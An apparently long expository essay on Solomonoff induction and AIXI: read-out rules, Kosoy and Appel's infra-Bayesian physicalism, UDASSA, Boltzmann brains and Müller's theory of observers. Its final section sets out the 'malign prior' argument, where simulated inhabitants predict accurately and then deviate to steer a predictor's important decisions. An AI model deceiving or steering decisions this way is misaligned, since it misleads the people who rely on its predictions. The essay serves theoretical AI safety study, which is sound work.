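The two grids already differ at step 3, where the northern tile is black under A and grey under B, but Cai sees both as cyan. Under B, the grey then spreads to the north-western corner, which Cai can't see, and from there to the visible western tile. The eighteenth colour is therefore yellow under A and magenta under B. From then on, A alternates between CYYY and CYCM, and B between CYYY and CMCM.

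### Lengths and odds

Suppose the parts that the two programs share (the grid, its starting state, Cai's place, the basic colour code and the law of exchange) take 60 bits, A's additional laws take 24, and B's exception for the north takes 14. Then A is 84 bits long and B is 74. Both have reproduced the data, so the odds are 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, in favour of B. If these were the only two programs, the predictor would give a probability of 99.9% that the eighteenth colour is magenta.

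A different reference machine could reverse this. If its code had no short way to single out a direction, the exception might take 30 bits instead of 14. A would then be 6 bits shorter than B, and the odds would be 64 to 1 for yellow.

These odds compare only two programs, and neither would get much of the full posterior. Storing sixteen colours takes only about 25 bits (16 × log₂ 3), so a stored copy is shorter than either automaton. More data from this grid wouldn't favour either automaton, because the grid soon repeats itself and a short local model can print the repeating pattern. Any deterministic law on nine tiles has to repeat eventually, since the grid has only 3⁹ = 19,683 states. Cai's world would have to be larger and more eventful for simulating it to save any bits, but the trade-off between simpler laws and a simpler read-out would work the same way there.

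### One price for every bit

A program's weight depends only on its total length, so ten bits saved in the read-out rule offset ten bits added to the laws. The prior can therefore favour worse physics if it makes the data easier to read off. For example, on the second reference machine, if B's world is the real one, the posterior favours A's false laws by 64 to 1 because they make a clause about the north unnecessary. The game-like hybrids that compete with the robot's physics program benefit from the same trade-off.

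Penalizing complexity equally in the laws and the read-out rule also has some merit. Bensinger warns that if read-out rules can be arbitrarily complicated, the universe could consist of a single apricot, with a separate rule linking each of its atoms to some complex experience. If the rules have to be extremely simple, the world must consist of things shaped like the agent's own experiences. Solomonoff's prior gives the apricot world almost no weight, because its read-out rule would have to contain nearly the whole record.

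Sometimes the longer read-out rule is also the right one. Suppose one of a camera's two million pixels is stuck on black. A read-out rule can specify the pixel in 21 bits. Explaining the fault through the laws instead would take far more bits, because the laws would have to include a dark speck that follows this camera everywhere.

A program also doesn't mark where the laws end and the read-out begins. We could rewrite B's exception as a law about a filter between Cai and its northern neighbour, and the program would print the same colours. A prior that penalized read-out bits more than law bits would need a rule for telling the two parts apart.

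### What more data can settle

The eighteenth colour distinguishes A from B. If B has 1,024 times the weight of A and the colour is yellow, the predictor incurs a loss of about 10 bits at that step and eliminates B.

Data can't distinguish two hypotheses that make the same predictions about everything the agent will see. If B's grid had a fourth row below the row of black tiles, the black tiles would wall it off from Cai, because under B's law they never change and never affect their neighbours. Programs with different fourth rows would print the same colours forever, so their relative weights would never change. This wouldn't make a predictor any less accurate. But if Cai could act, and one of its actions turned a black tile white, the programs would make different predictions about what follows that action, and Cai could never learn which was right by watching alone.

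Other hypotheses agree until a particular event, which may happen late or never. Vanessa Kosoy's case against the whole scheme centres on one of these hypotheses.

### Kosoy's objection

In episode 14 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2022), Kosoy imagines someone throwing a towel over an AI's camera, which turns every pixel black. One program follows ordinary physics throughout. Another does so until all the pixels are black, then changes the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism. Testing whether the pixels are all black adds only a few bits to the second program, because it already contains the read-out rule and so has the pixel values available. A physicist would still dismiss this program at once, because nothing in the laws of nature singles out this camera.

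If the test and the new constant together take 20 bits, the second program has about a millionth of the ordinary program's weight when the towel lands. There are many such programs, one for each thing that might happen in the dark. If the test alone takes 10 bits, their combined weight could be at most about a thousandth of the ordinary program's. That is more than a sensible physicist would give them, but hardly enough to affect predictions, and an agent whose camera has been dark before will already have eliminated most of them.

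*Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a late-2021 post by Kosoy and Appel, traces the problem to the form of AIXI's hypotheses. They have to describe the world as a source of percepts for one agent, so the laws of physics alone don't qualify. The laws need an added "bridge rule" that covers both the location and the read-out, and Kosoy and Appel expect this rule to be longer than the laws. The reason for preferring short programs was that the world seems to follow simple laws, but the true hypothesis isn't simple in this form. The prior also doesn't favour being a robot over being a clump of dust in outer space, since reading data off the dust takes about as many bits.

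They also argue that such an agent can't reason about its origins. Because it takes its own existence as given, it can't treat the fact that evolution explains its existence as evidence for evolution. This seems too strong for Solomonoff's prior. A physics-with-location program needs extra bits if its laws rarely produce a camera, so a theory that makes cameras likely does gain weight.

### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

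Kosoy and Appel's alternative, infra-Bayesian physicalism, drops the bridge rule. A hypothesis describes only the world, and the agent looks for places in that world where its own program is running.

The "infra-Bayesian" part allows a hypothesis to be a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so a hypothesis can leave some things unspecified. The agent judges a plan by its worst expected result over the set. Filan and Kosoy discuss a data stream in which the even-numbered bits follow a learnable rule and the odd-numbered bits fit nothing in the prior. An ordinary Bayesian may fail to learn the rule for the even bits, but an agent with a hypothesis that leaves the odd bits unspecified can learn it. An agent that is part of the world needs such hypotheses because it can't hold a complete model of something larger than itself.

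Each hypothesis is a joint belief about physics and computations. It has a set Φ of possible physical histories, described in whatever terms suit the theory, and a set Γ of possible assignments of outputs to programs. The belief, Θ, is a set of distributions over pairs from Γ and Φ, and it records connections between computations and physics. For example, we expect the number a computer displays to match the result of its calculation, even when we are unsure of both.

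The bridge transform uses these connections to work out which programs the physical world runs. For a program that outputs 0 or 1, the idea is as follows:

1. Suppose the output is 0, and see what Θ then implies about the physical world.
2. Suppose the output is 1, and do the same.
3. Compare the results. If no physical history is possible in both cases, the world is certainly running the program. If the two cases look exactly alike, nothing shows that it is.

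In an intermediate case, a lamp might light with probability 0.9 when a program outputs 1 and 0.3 when it outputs 0. The difference is 0.6, so the world runs the program with probability at least 0.6. This comparison requires uncertainty about the output, because a single distribution that already settles what every program outputs leaves no second case to compare.

The full definition handles all programs at once. It adds to each pair (y, x) from Γ and Φ a set α, which contains y and all the other assignments of outputs that the physical facts don't rule out. A distribution θ over such triples belongs to the transform if, for every function s from Γ to itself, replacing y by s(y), discarding the cases where s(y) is not in α, and then ignoring α gives a member of Θ. This means that the outputs of programs can be changed freely as long as they stay consistent with the physical facts.

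The agent locates itself by applying the transform to its own source code, a program that takes a history of observations and returns an action. In Kosoy's example, suppose that the program returns "lift the left hand" when given the input "red room", and then suppose that it returns "lift the right hand" instead. If the physical world differs between the two cases, the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. The hypothesis doesn't have to specify a camera or which physical states count as red.

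Under this test, a physicalist Cai would treat A and B as worlds without Cai, because nothing in either depends on what Cai's program returns. The middle tile stays black regardless. This seems right, because a single tile with three possible shades can't carry out Cai's calculations. In a grid large enough to carry them out, the quirk about northern greys would be a physical fact about the tiles that make up Cai's sensors. The hypothesis would then have to account for the quirk through the laws, the starting state or chance, so it would need more bits to describe the world, offsetting some of those saved on the read-out rule.

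The towel case turns out better. According to Kosoy and Appel, tying a change in physics to this one camera going dark now takes about as many extra bits as the agent's source code, instead of a few.

Removing the penalty for specifying a location creates a new difficulty. In Solomonoff's prior, the universe of all binary numbers would get the most weight if finding the record in it didn't require a long address. Kosoy and Appel answer that hypotheses of this kind, which run the agent on too many different inputs, have little influence on its choices, because everything happens whatever the agent does. This answer works for most goals, but they mention goals that depend only on the agent's actions as an exception, though they consider such goals contrived.

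A more serious problem is the monotonicity principle. The transform can never rule out that a program is running, because a finer description of the world might still reveal it. The agent plans for the worst case, so it gains nothing by trying to prevent a computation, and it must value more computation at least as much as less. Destroying everything is then the worst possible outcome, although people can easily imagine worlds worse than nothing. In a later review, Kosoy called this the strongest objection to the theory and said that every solution so far required accepting something strange.

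The theory also doesn't repair AIXI, which is uncomputable and so has no finite source code to look for. Kosoy told Filan that some related agents might learn physicalism if they could use a computer to run short versions of their own code, but that this was still a little unclear. Bensinger would keep read-out rules and have the agent treat them as separate, uncertain hypotheses, with a preference for simple ones. A commenter on Bensinger's posts thought that even trying to get rid of them was a mistake. A theory about fields does need some connection to a record made of colours, and in Kosoy and Appel's theory the agent's source code provides it.

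### A prior over worlds that contain observers

A less drastic proposal applies the simplicity prior to whole worlds, then discards those without observers and rescales the weights of the rest. In its favour, our laws look much longer than an empty world would need, but perhaps not much longer than a world with observers needs, since the shortest program for an observer is probably long too. The laws we find also don't privilege anyone's point of view, which would be surprising if the world were a program for producing one agent's data.

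Solomonoff's posterior also eliminates empty worlds once the data are rich, so the two approaches differ mainly over the read-out rule and the location. The proposal has an advantage on the read-out rule, because it applies the same test for observers to every world, and the length of the test therefore doesn't affect the odds between worlds. The location still matters, because we have to divide each world's weight among its observers to predict the next observation. If a world has 2⁴⁰ observers with equal shares, each receives as little weight as it would with a 40-bit address. The universe of all binary numbers arguably passes the test too, because it contains descriptions of every observer.

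### How much a constant matters

Defenders of Solomonoff's prior can reply that the length of the read-out rule is a constant that counts only once. By the error bound, the rule adds at most about its own length in bits to the total loss. In the robot example, data from the camera made up for a difference of 90,000 bits in under a second.

Kosoy and Appel raise this reply themselves and answer that learning to act can take much longer than learning to predict. Their example is a password. Suppose it has 20 binary digits, all passwords are equally likely, and the agent tries them one by one. It expects each attempt to fail and is right every time but the last. The predictor's total loss by the time the password works is exactly 20 bits, but finding it can take about a million attempts. The agent can learn a camera's read-out rule from the images whatever it does, but it can learn how motor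 commands translate into movements only by acting, so that translation is more like a password.

When a mistake is fatal, as at the top of the robot's staircase, far smaller constants matter. If the true program is d bits longer than a rival that has matched it so far, AIXI will risk losing C units of reward to gain 1 whenever d is greater than $\log_2 C$. Ten bits are enough to make it risk the staircase's loss of 1,000, and 30 bits are enough for a loss of a billion. Even a read-out rule of a few thousand bits is far longer than that.

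The constant does this damage only if the rival program has a much shorter read-out rule and still matches the record up to the fatal choice. The towel program contains the same read-out rule as ordinary physics, so the constant cancels. Its 20 extra bits give it about a millionth of the weight of ordinary physics, so it can affect a choice only when about a million times the ordinary stakes depend on it. Kosoy suggests that a rival that meets both conditions might save a hundred bits, which would put it ahead by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, to 1.

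## Coin flips and copied observers: how weight is spread over locations

The programs for the robot's camera had to locate only one camera, and chance determined only part of its record. If chance instead determines the whole record, or if many places in the simulated world produce exactly the same record, the laws matter less than the bits that pick out one outcome or place among many.

### A million coin flips

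An observer flips a quantum coin a million times and finds no pattern in the results. Physics gives a chance of $2^{-1000}$ that the next thousand flips all come up heads, the same as for any other sequence of that length. The forum post *Born probabilities vs. the universal prior* argues that Solomonoff's prior makes a thousand heads far more likely than that. Every program that fits the record already encodes the million flips, so those bits add the same length whichever continuation follows. Printing a thousand heads next takes hardly any more code, while printing a patternless sequence takes about a thousand more bits. Regular continuations should therefore get most of the weight, however many flips came before, which is not what we see with real quantum coins.

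The argument is right that a thousand heads gets more probability than any particular patternless sequence. But the copier, which prints its input tape, can produce all of the almost $2^{1000}$ patternless sequences. Each gets only $2^{-1000}$ of the copier's weight, but together they get nearly all of it, so the total doesn't shrink as the copier reads more flips. The weight of the program that switches to heads has to be compared with this total.

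It also has to contain the moment of the switch. In the comments on a companion post, *Born rule or universal prior?*, one participant noted that "copy n flips, then print heads" needs about log n bits to specify n. Another corrected this to K(n), since some very large numbers have short descriptions. If the copier takes c bits and the instruction to switch takes 10, the weight of the switching program relative to the copier's is

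$$\frac{2^{-(c+10+K(n)+n)}}{2^{-(c+n)}}=2^{-10-K(n)} .$$

A million is a round number, so suppose K(n) is 15 bits. The ratio is then $2^{-25}$, or one in 34 million. This is roughly the probability that the prior gives to a thousand heads from that point, and it is about $2^{975}$ times the $2^{-1000}$ that physics gives for an ideal coin. If every flip did start to come up heads, the two programs would be equally probable after 25 flips, and after 35 the odds would be 1,000 to 1 that the coin had stopped behaving randomly. Most experimenters would have checked the equipment by then, since real devices jam, and for the same reason $2^{-1000}$ would be a poor estimate for any real device.

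One participant worried that the prior would predict a switch after 3↑↑↑↑3 flips, a number far too large to write out but with a very short definition. This is another case of the prior's slight preference for breaks at round numbers. K(n) is perhaps a few dozen bits, so the probability is still small. Another participant noted that a program that could refer to the present moment wouldn't have to specify n. Programs on the reference machine can't refer to the observer's present, so this shortcut isn't available to them.

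The weights of the switching programs also have a finite sum. A tape of coin tosses can begin with the shortest program for at most one number, so the probabilities $2^{-K(n)}$ add up to at most 1. Hence

$$\sum_{n}2^{-10-K(n)}\;\le\;2^{-10}.$$

Before the first flip, the programs that will ever switch to heads together have less than a thousandth of the copier's weight. If they were the copier's only rivals, the predictor's total loss over an unlimited number of flips would exceed a fair-coin model's by at most $\log_2(1+2^{-10})$, or about 0.0014 bits. The same kind of calculation applies to a source that prints only ones. Müller (2017), in *Could the physical world be emergent instead of fundamental*, puts the probability of a zero after n ones at roughly 1/n, which is about what a typical K(n) gives.

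The companion post's author had pictured the prior as a mixture of deterministic programs that each print one infinite string, and eventually withdrew the argument. The author had also suggested testing the prior by flipping a coin, searching for short programs that reproduce the result, and counting a failure to find one as evidence against it. A participant replied that anyone who moves toward the fair-coin model after such a failure must have started with a mixture of that model and the universal prior, and that this mixture is itself a universal prior.

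AIXI can still lose reward by betting on coin flips. Suppose a ticket costs 1 unit of reward and pays $2^{40}$ units if the next thousand flips are all heads. After a million flips, the ticket's expected value is about $2^{15}$, or 33,000 units, so AIXI buys it and almost certainly loses. If we count only the programs that switch to heads, AIXI buys a ticket after n flips whenever K(n) is below 30. Fewer than $2^{30}$ numbers satisfy this, so the losses eventually stop, but they could reach a billion units.

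### A random law or a random address

A program can produce the flips in two ways. It can simulate a law that leaves each flip to chance and read the outcomes from the tape. Or it can simulate a deterministic world that splits into two branches at each flip, and read from the tape the address of the branch whose record it prints. If the code takes $L_C$ bits in the first case and $L_B$ in the second, the weights after $n$ flips are $2^{-(L_C+n)}$ and $2^{-(L_B+n)}$. Both programs give the next flip a probability of 1/2 for heads, and the ratio of their weights is $2^{L_B-L_C}$ for every $n$, so no record of flips can favour one over the other.

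Suppose quantum theory gives one outcome of a measurement a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. A program that counts branches uses one address bit to choose between them, so it predicts 50% for each and needs 1,000 bits to reproduce 1,000 measurements. A program that assigns nine tenths of all possible tapes to the likelier branch needs 0.15 bits for each common outcome and 3.32 for each rare one, or about 469 bits for a record with 900 common outcomes and 100 rare ones. The second program therefore gives this record about $2^{531}$ times as much weight as the first.

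*Quantum Probability as an Application of Data Compression Principles* (Randall, 2016) discusses the same conflict. In quantum theory, probabilities come from the squared size of each branch's part of the wave function (the Born rule), and counting worlds, outcomes or observers gives different numbers. Solomonoff's prior doesn't explain why the Born rule holds. Under the prior, the rule for choosing a branch is one more piece of code, and the data shift weight to the code that gets the frequencies right, as they do with any other law.

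### Many observers with the same record

Now suppose the simulated world contains N observers, perhaps duplicates on distant planets, whose records are identical so far but who will see different things next. The world has V cells, and reading at any of N of these cells reproduces the data. The combination of laws, initial state and read-out rule takes L bits to specify.

One kind of program gives the coordinates of a cell, which takes $\log_2 V$ bits. N different addresses work, so the total weight is

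$$N\cdot 2^{-(L+\log_2 V)}=2^{-L}\,\frac{N}{V}.$$

Twice as many copies in the same space get twice the weight. If the space doubles too, the weight doesn't change, because only the density of copies matters.

Another kind of program searches the world for observers of the right sort, lists them in a fixed order, and takes the i-th. Suppose the search code takes b bits and finds only the copies. The total weight is then

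$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}2^{-(L+b+K(i))}\;\le\;2^{-(L+b)} .$$

This is the coin-flip sum with each copy's number in place of the number of flips. Its upper limit is the same for ten copies as for ten trillion. If the program first counts the copies and then uses an index of $\log_2 N$ bits, the total is exactly $2^{-(L+b)}$, which does not depend on the number of copies, $N$.

Coordinates have more total weight when $b > \log_2(V/N)$. For example, specifying a cell in the observable universe's history takes 817 bits, and the search code might take 700.

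| Copies | Effective bits by coordinates | Effective bits by search | Effect of doubling the copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 817 | 700 | Almost none |
| $2^{20}$ | 797 | 700 | Almost none |
| $2^{200}$ | 617 | 700 | Doubles the total weight |

If the search code takes 5,000 bits, coordinates get more weight than the search even for a single observer, so the number of observers matters from the first one. In a universe of $2^{10{,}000}$ cells with one observer, the search gets more weight again, because its code doesn't grow with the size of the world. Nobody has written either program, but the search might need little additional code, even though recognising cameras in raw physics seems to take thousands of bits. The read-out rule for a moving camera already contains code that tracks the cable, and a search could reuse much of it.

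The form of the address also affects what the program predicts next. Suppose there are three copies, and the first will see red and the other two blue. Coordinates of equal length give red a probability of 1/3. An index written as 1, 01 or 001 gives the copies relative weights of 4, 2 and 1, which raises the probability of red to 4/7. In an infinite world, some places must get more weight than others, since infinitely many equal positive weights can't have a finite sum.

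### UDASSA

Some people use this prior to reason about who and where they are. This approach is called UDASSA, short for "universal distribution" and "absolute self-selection assumption". According to the wiki page *UDASSA*, Wei Dai first proposed it on a mailing list, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano seems to have reinvented it in 2011. *UD + ASSA* (Finney, 2005), posted to the same list, is an early statement of it.

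Hal Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* uses the observer-moment as its basic unit, a stretch of experience too short to contain any noticeable change. Each observer-moment corresponds to a string, and its measure is the probability that a universal machine with random input prints that string. On this view, you should expect to be an observer-moment with high measure. Finney strongly suspects that most of the measure of observers like us comes from what amount to physics-with-location programs. He also says that more copies of a pattern give it more measure. Christiano's *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* similarly argues that many copies of a brain make its thoughts easier to specify.

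The calculations above show that this is true for coordinates but not for a search. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the same point in a critique of UDASSA. He compares a physics-with-location program to a machine that builds a world and then lowers a claw into it to extract someone's observations. UDASSA's usual conclusions assume that the shortest programs work this way, and that the code for the world and the code for the claw are separate parts of the input. Carlsmith finds the second assumption less secure. A short program might, for instance, reuse the code for its laws as an address, which would make one arbitrary place in the world unusually easy to find.

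In one of Carlsmith's examples, God flips a coin and creates ten people if it lands heads and ninety if it lands tails, all with the same experiences. Two standard rules give different answers about what these people should believe. The self-indication assumption weights worlds in proportion to the number of people in your situation, so it gives heads a probability of 1/10. The self-sampling assumption treats you as a random member of whichever world exists, so it gives heads 1/2. Coordinate addresses produce the first answer if both worlds are equally large, and a search that finds only these people produces the second. Carlsmith then adds details such as rooms numbered with primes, hats of increasing size, and pigeons singing Britney Spears songs. Any of these might give some people shorter addresses than others, and there is no obvious way to work out which people.

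His other main objection is that the favoured people aren't special in any way that should matter. Suppose the program finds people by their room numbers, written in binary, and the reference machine's tape has three symbols, so that each extra digit divides the weight by three. The person in room 1 then has 27 times the weight of the person in room 10, whose number is 1010 in binary. Suppose you wake up once in room 1 and once in room 2, with no memory of the other waking. Each time, you should be 75% confident of being in room 1. You should therefore accept a bet that pays $30 in room 1 and costs $70 in room 2, because its expected gain is $5. But you accept it in both rooms, so you lose $40 overall.

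The error bound offers little protection here. It does limit the loss for each copy's record, because the person in room 10 loses less than 5 bits more than the person in room 1. A person who kept records over many repetitions would soon learn the right frequencies. Someone who wakes each time with no memory of earlier results can't learn them, and can make the same mistake indefinitely.

This favouritism lets UDASSA handle infinite worlds. Belief can't be divided equally among infinitely many people, as the self-indication assumption would require, but a prior over addresses gives each person a definite share. King and Ravid's *UDASSA* (2023) mentions another advantage, dominance in a new setting: the likelihood ratio of any other rule for sampling observers to UDASSA has a bound that depends only on the other rule's complexity. This helps only if later observations can distinguish the two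 rules.

Carlsmith also asks why, if simple addresses are so favoured, he isn't a quark. Reading at a random place gives you part of a rock or a patch of empty space, and finding a person's observations takes much more code. This is a problem for UDASSA as an explanation of why anyone is an observer at all, but not for a predictor, which receives its data first and considers only programs that print them. Finney answers that we should compare ourselves only with objects of similar nature and complexity, but this assumes that we are observers, which is what UDASSA was supposed to explain.

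### Copies made partway through a record

Wei Dai later gave up UDASSA, for reasons collected in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. In his thought experiment, a mad scientist has uploaded you to a computer and throws a fair ten-sided die. If it lands on 0, the scientist makes 90 more copies of you, running in parallel. You then guess whether it landed on 0, and if you are right, the scientist supports your family. There are 91 copies of you if the die shows 0 and nine across the other nine cases, so the self-selection assumption gives 0 a probability of 91%. Dai would still answer "no", because he cares about whether his family gets the money, and with that answer they get it in nine cases out of ten, however many copies there are.

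A commenter objected that Solomonoff induction wouldn't give 91%, since the program needs extra bits to specify which copy to follow. Whether this is right depends on the data. If the data stream began before the copying, a program can locate the original once and follow it. When the original becomes 91 copies, choosing one takes $\log_2 91 \approx 6.5$ bits. Each copy then has 1/91 of the original's weight, so the total is unchanged and 0 keeps its probability of 10%.

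A program could instead locate a copy afterwards and read the earlier part of the stream from the copy's memory. Such programs gain weight from extra copies, but they need code to decode the memory. If this code takes 100 bits more than following the original, the number of copies would begin to matter only at around $2^{100}$, far more than 91. A single observer-moment has no earlier stream to follow. Every program has to read the copy's present state, so the 91% answer is correct if coordinates are the shortest addresses.

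AIXI's history of percepts is a stream, so it would normally follow the 10% calculation. If each copy received its own reward for a correct guess, AIXI would answer "no", while an agent that treated itself as a random observer-moment would answer "yes".

Christiano argues that thickness also matters: a simulated person on a computer two atoms thick gets twice the weight of one on a computer one atom thick, because there are twice as many places to read the simulation. Splitting the thicker computer into two layers would then leave the total weight unchanged, which he thinks is right. But a simulated person should also pay to run on thicker hardware, even though they would never notice the difference. Carlsmith replies that the doubling arises because the program locates the simulation by addressing atoms. A program that listed computations instead would count the thick computer once.

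Dai's remaining objections concern the prior itself. There are infinitely many universal machines, and nothing makes one of them the right choice for an objective measure. Computable structures are also a small part of mathematics, and he sees no reason to be certain that the others don't exist. He concludes that a measure over outcomes may express how much someone cares about each, in which case it can differ from person to person.

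### Müller's theory of observer states

An observer-moment is a snapshot, so its measure doesn't determine what the observer will experience next. Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, tries to connect one moment to the next. He takes the state of the whole brain as the data, because damage to the visual cortex changes what a person sees even if the signals from the eyes stay the same. From the universal prior he derives a weight of about $2^{-K(b|a)}$ for a future state b given a present state a, where K(b|a) is the length of the shortest program that turns a into b. States that a short program can compute from the present one therefore get more weight.

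Markus Müller's *Law without law*, introduced with the robot's case, also works with whole states. Each state is a finite string that encodes everything the observer perceives and remembers, consciously or not, and the prior sets the chance of each next state given the states so far. Müller means an objective chance, not a degree of belief. For example, an insect crawling over the edge of a table has a high chance of falling, even if it is too simple to believe anything.

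Any state may follow any other, so a bat's state could in principle be followed by a person's, but the prior makes such a change extremely unlikely. Müller also shows that the choice of encoding for the states doesn't matter, and that the theory is the same for every reference machine in a certain infinite class. This weakens Dai's objection about the machine but doesn't remove it, because someone still has to choose the class.

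The convergence theorems described earlier explain why an observer will seem to live in a world with simple, probabilistic laws. Suppose the world that Alice seems to inhabit contains Bob. The laws of her world give probabilities for what she will see happen to him, while Bob's own state determines the probabilities of what he experiences. Müller also proves that, under suitable conditions, these two sets of probabilities converge as Bob accumulates observations. In Müller's theory, objective reality consists of this agreement.

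The agreement can fail in extreme cases. Alice might then see a Bob whose behaviour doesn't match the chances that govern any first-person experience. Müller calls such a Bob a "probabilistic zombie". Bob might also die in Alice's world while his own sequence of states continues, since in the theory there is always a next state.

### Boltzmann brains

Some cosmological models predict a practically endless future of nearly empty space, in which random fluctuations very rarely assemble a brain with false memories. With enough time, these Boltzmann brains outnumber ordinary observers. If some of them have exactly your memories, it seems you should expect to be one, and to see your surroundings dissolve within moments.

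Solomonoff's prior avoids this conclusion if the record is long. Let d be the chance that a fluctuation at a given cell produces exactly the observer's record of n bits. The weights of all possible addresses add up to at most 1, so the expected weight on addresses of fluctuations that produce the record is at most d, however many there are. Thermal fluctuations are no more likely to produce a record that looks like a lawful past than any other record, so d is at most about $2^{-n}$. An ordinary camera takes about 817 bits for the location, plus 0.3 bits per bit of record in the earlier example. For a record of a million bits, the camera takes 300,817 bits and the fluctuations take at least 1,000,000. A Boltzmann brain is in effect a stored copy of the data, so it gets less weight than the physics program for the same reason that a stored copy does.

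The result depends on early times having short addresses. If every cell in the history had an address of the same length, each observer would have equal weight, and given a long enough future, Boltzmann brains would together outweigh ordinary observers.

Müller reaches the same practical conclusion by a different argument, in which the chance of your next experience depends only on your present state. An ordinary observer and a Boltzmann brain with the same memories are in the same state, so there is no further fact about which of them you are, and the number of Boltzmann brains does not affect what you experience next. A state that records a long, regular past is most likely to be followed by one that continues that past.

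### Algorithmic idealism and simulated observers

Müller's *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026) restates the theory as an answer to the question of what you should believe you will experience next. It opens with a dying patient who has paid a company to scan and simulate his brain and asks his doctor whether he will wake up in the simulation. The doctor, a physicalist, says this isn't a real question, because the patient already knows everything that will happen in the world: his body will die and a computer will run a program. Müller thinks the question has a probabilistic answer, which depends on how the information in the patient's present state is related to the states the simulation would produce.

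He also claims that shutting down a simulation doesn't generally end the existence of those inside it. Their next states depend on their present ones, and a computer in someone else's world is only one of the places where those states occur. A counting rule such as Christiano's would give a different result, because the shutdown removes some of the locations at which a program could read the inhabitants' experiences. Simulations that someone runs to influence a predictor raise a separate problem, because the simulator chooses what the inhabitants see next.

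Only the patient could check what he experiences after the scan. Müller accepts this, but argues that we should trust the theory about such private experiments because it predicts ordinary ones correctly. That success gives the theory less support than it seems to, because the convergence theorems lead us to expect it in almost any lawful world. We would also expect it from a rival theory that uses a universal prior for ordinary predictions but a different rule for copied or simulated observers.

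## A simple universe whose inhabitants try to steer the predictions

Mark Xu lists four programs for predicting what a person types. The last simulates a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that programs of this kind may receive most of the posterior probability whenever someone uses Solomonoff's prior for an important decision. The inhabitants would have their own aims and could use their share of the posterior to change the decision. People who accept this argument therefore call the prior "malign".

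Such a program simulates a lawful world and reads the data from one place in it, so it counts as a physics-with-location program. The conjecture about physics could therefore be true even if most of the weight were on the wrong world.

### How the argument runs

Christiano begins with the length of the physics program, the one we would like to dominate the predictions. A robot's camera is no simpler to describe than any other object on Earth, even though it matters more. In the worked example, the physics program needed 16,000 bits for the laws and initial state and another 84,000 for the camera's location and read-out rule. Because those 84,000 bits add so much length, a program that produces the same record in a different way could be shorter.

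A very short program can specify a universe. Christiano expects that Turing machines with only two to four internal states can probably run a physics rich enough for life. The instruction table of a four-state machine with one tape and two symbols takes about 32 bits. Life would appear in some of these universes and, given enough time, would spread until it controlled most of what happens there.

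The program also needs a rule for reading data out of the universe. In a cellular automaton, the rule might print the state of one particular cell at regular intervals. Inhabitants who have worked out the laws of their universe can list such rules, starting with the shortest, and see which ones have output they can affect. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives an example from our own universe: a program that, from the year 2100, prints 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 otherwise. The program is too long to have much weight, but anyone who could move iron to the Moon would control what it prints.

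Next, the inhabitants decide what to write. They search other universes for places where someone feeds data to a predictor that uses this prior and then acts on its predictions. They prefer predictors whose reference machine gives their own universe a short program, because they have negligible influence on the others. They pick one of these places at random, weighted by how much they care about each, and write the data that the predictor there receives. If they pick the robot, the cell reproduces the camera's record and their program stays in the posterior. They then write something else when a false prediction would lead to a decision they want. The decision might be which program to run next, and the inhabitants might even get themselves recreated in the predictor's world.

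We can put this into the terms of the robot example. The inhabitants have to find our universe among all the others. If they weight universes by simplicity, that takes about as many bits as the physics program spends on its laws, so the laws cancel. Chance events cancel too, since the inhabitants can't know how they turned out and have to guess them with the same probabilities. Let D be the bits that the physics program spends on location and read-out, A the bits for the simple universe and its own read-out rule, s the probability that its inhabitants make the attempt and control the output, and q the share of their effort within our universe that goes to the robot's camera. The inhabitants' program then outweighs the physics program by a factor of

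$$2^{D-A}\,s\,q .$$

With D at 84,000, A at 200, s at $2^{-20}$ and q at $2^{-100}$, the factor is $2^{83{,}680}$. These numbers are invented, but they show why the argument is strong. Choosing one data stream out of $2^{100}$ takes 100 bits, whereas describing a camera's output in terms of fundamental physics may take tens of thousands. The code for the inhabitants' universe doesn't need to include that description, because the inhabitants find the camera by looking for it.

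### Why the deviation needs no extra code

Xu points out that the program for this universe needs no extra code to make its predictions deviate after a period of accuracy. The code contains laws, a starting state and a read-out rule. The accurate predictions and the later deviation both follow from what the inhabitants want, as the weather follows from the laws of physics, and a version in which they never deviated would need code to stop them. Kosoy's towel program, in contrast, is longer than one that only predicts correctly, because its code has to contain a test for the dark camera and a second value for the constant.

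A penalty still applies, but it enters through s. Most civilisations may have no interest in the project, and some that do may prefer to keep predicting honestly. If one in a thousand would carry it through, s increases by ten bits, as Christiano notes.

Xu compares the situation to an invented programming language, python^10, which ignores every character that doesn't appear ten times in a row. Writing a long program directly in python^10 makes it ten times longer, so it is shorter to spell out only the command exec this way and use it to run quoted text in ordinary Python. Nearly every short program in python^10 therefore runs its code as ordinary Python and loses any safeguard that python^10 has but Python lacks. A simple universe with intelligent inhabitants might play the same role in Solomonoff's prior as exec does in python^10.

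### Xu's estimates

Xu quantifies the argument using Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton in which each cell lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive.

| Quantity | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the Game of Life | 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes | Programs people have written in various languages |
| Starting pattern that leads to intelligent life | 8 bytes | Guess |
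| Rule for sampling one cell | 2 bytes | Guess |
| Whole program | About 16 bytes, with a range of 10 to 1,000 | Sum of the above, with a margin |
| Information in the data about the decision | At least a million bytes | Guess |
| Share of universes whose reference machine suits the inhabitants | One in a million to one in a billion | Guess |
| Share of decisions that are important | One in a thousand | Guess, meant to be conservative |

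Only the first row is based on something people have built. Xu uses the smallest figure in that row, six bytes, arguing that the inhabitants can focus on predictors whose reference machine describes the inhabitants' universe briefly. But a language that can describe the universe in six bytes must have very powerful commands, and predictors that use such a language may be rare.

The estimate for the starting pattern is much more speculative. Eight bytes, or 64 bits, can specify any pattern in an eight-by-eight square of cells. For comparison, Xu cites a ten-cell pattern that grows forever and a twelve-cell pattern that copies itself in a variant of the game. Nobody has shown that any pattern of that size leads to intelligent life. But the argument allows for a large error, because even if the whole program were a hundred times longer than 16 bytes, it would have 12,800 bits, far fewer than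 84,000.

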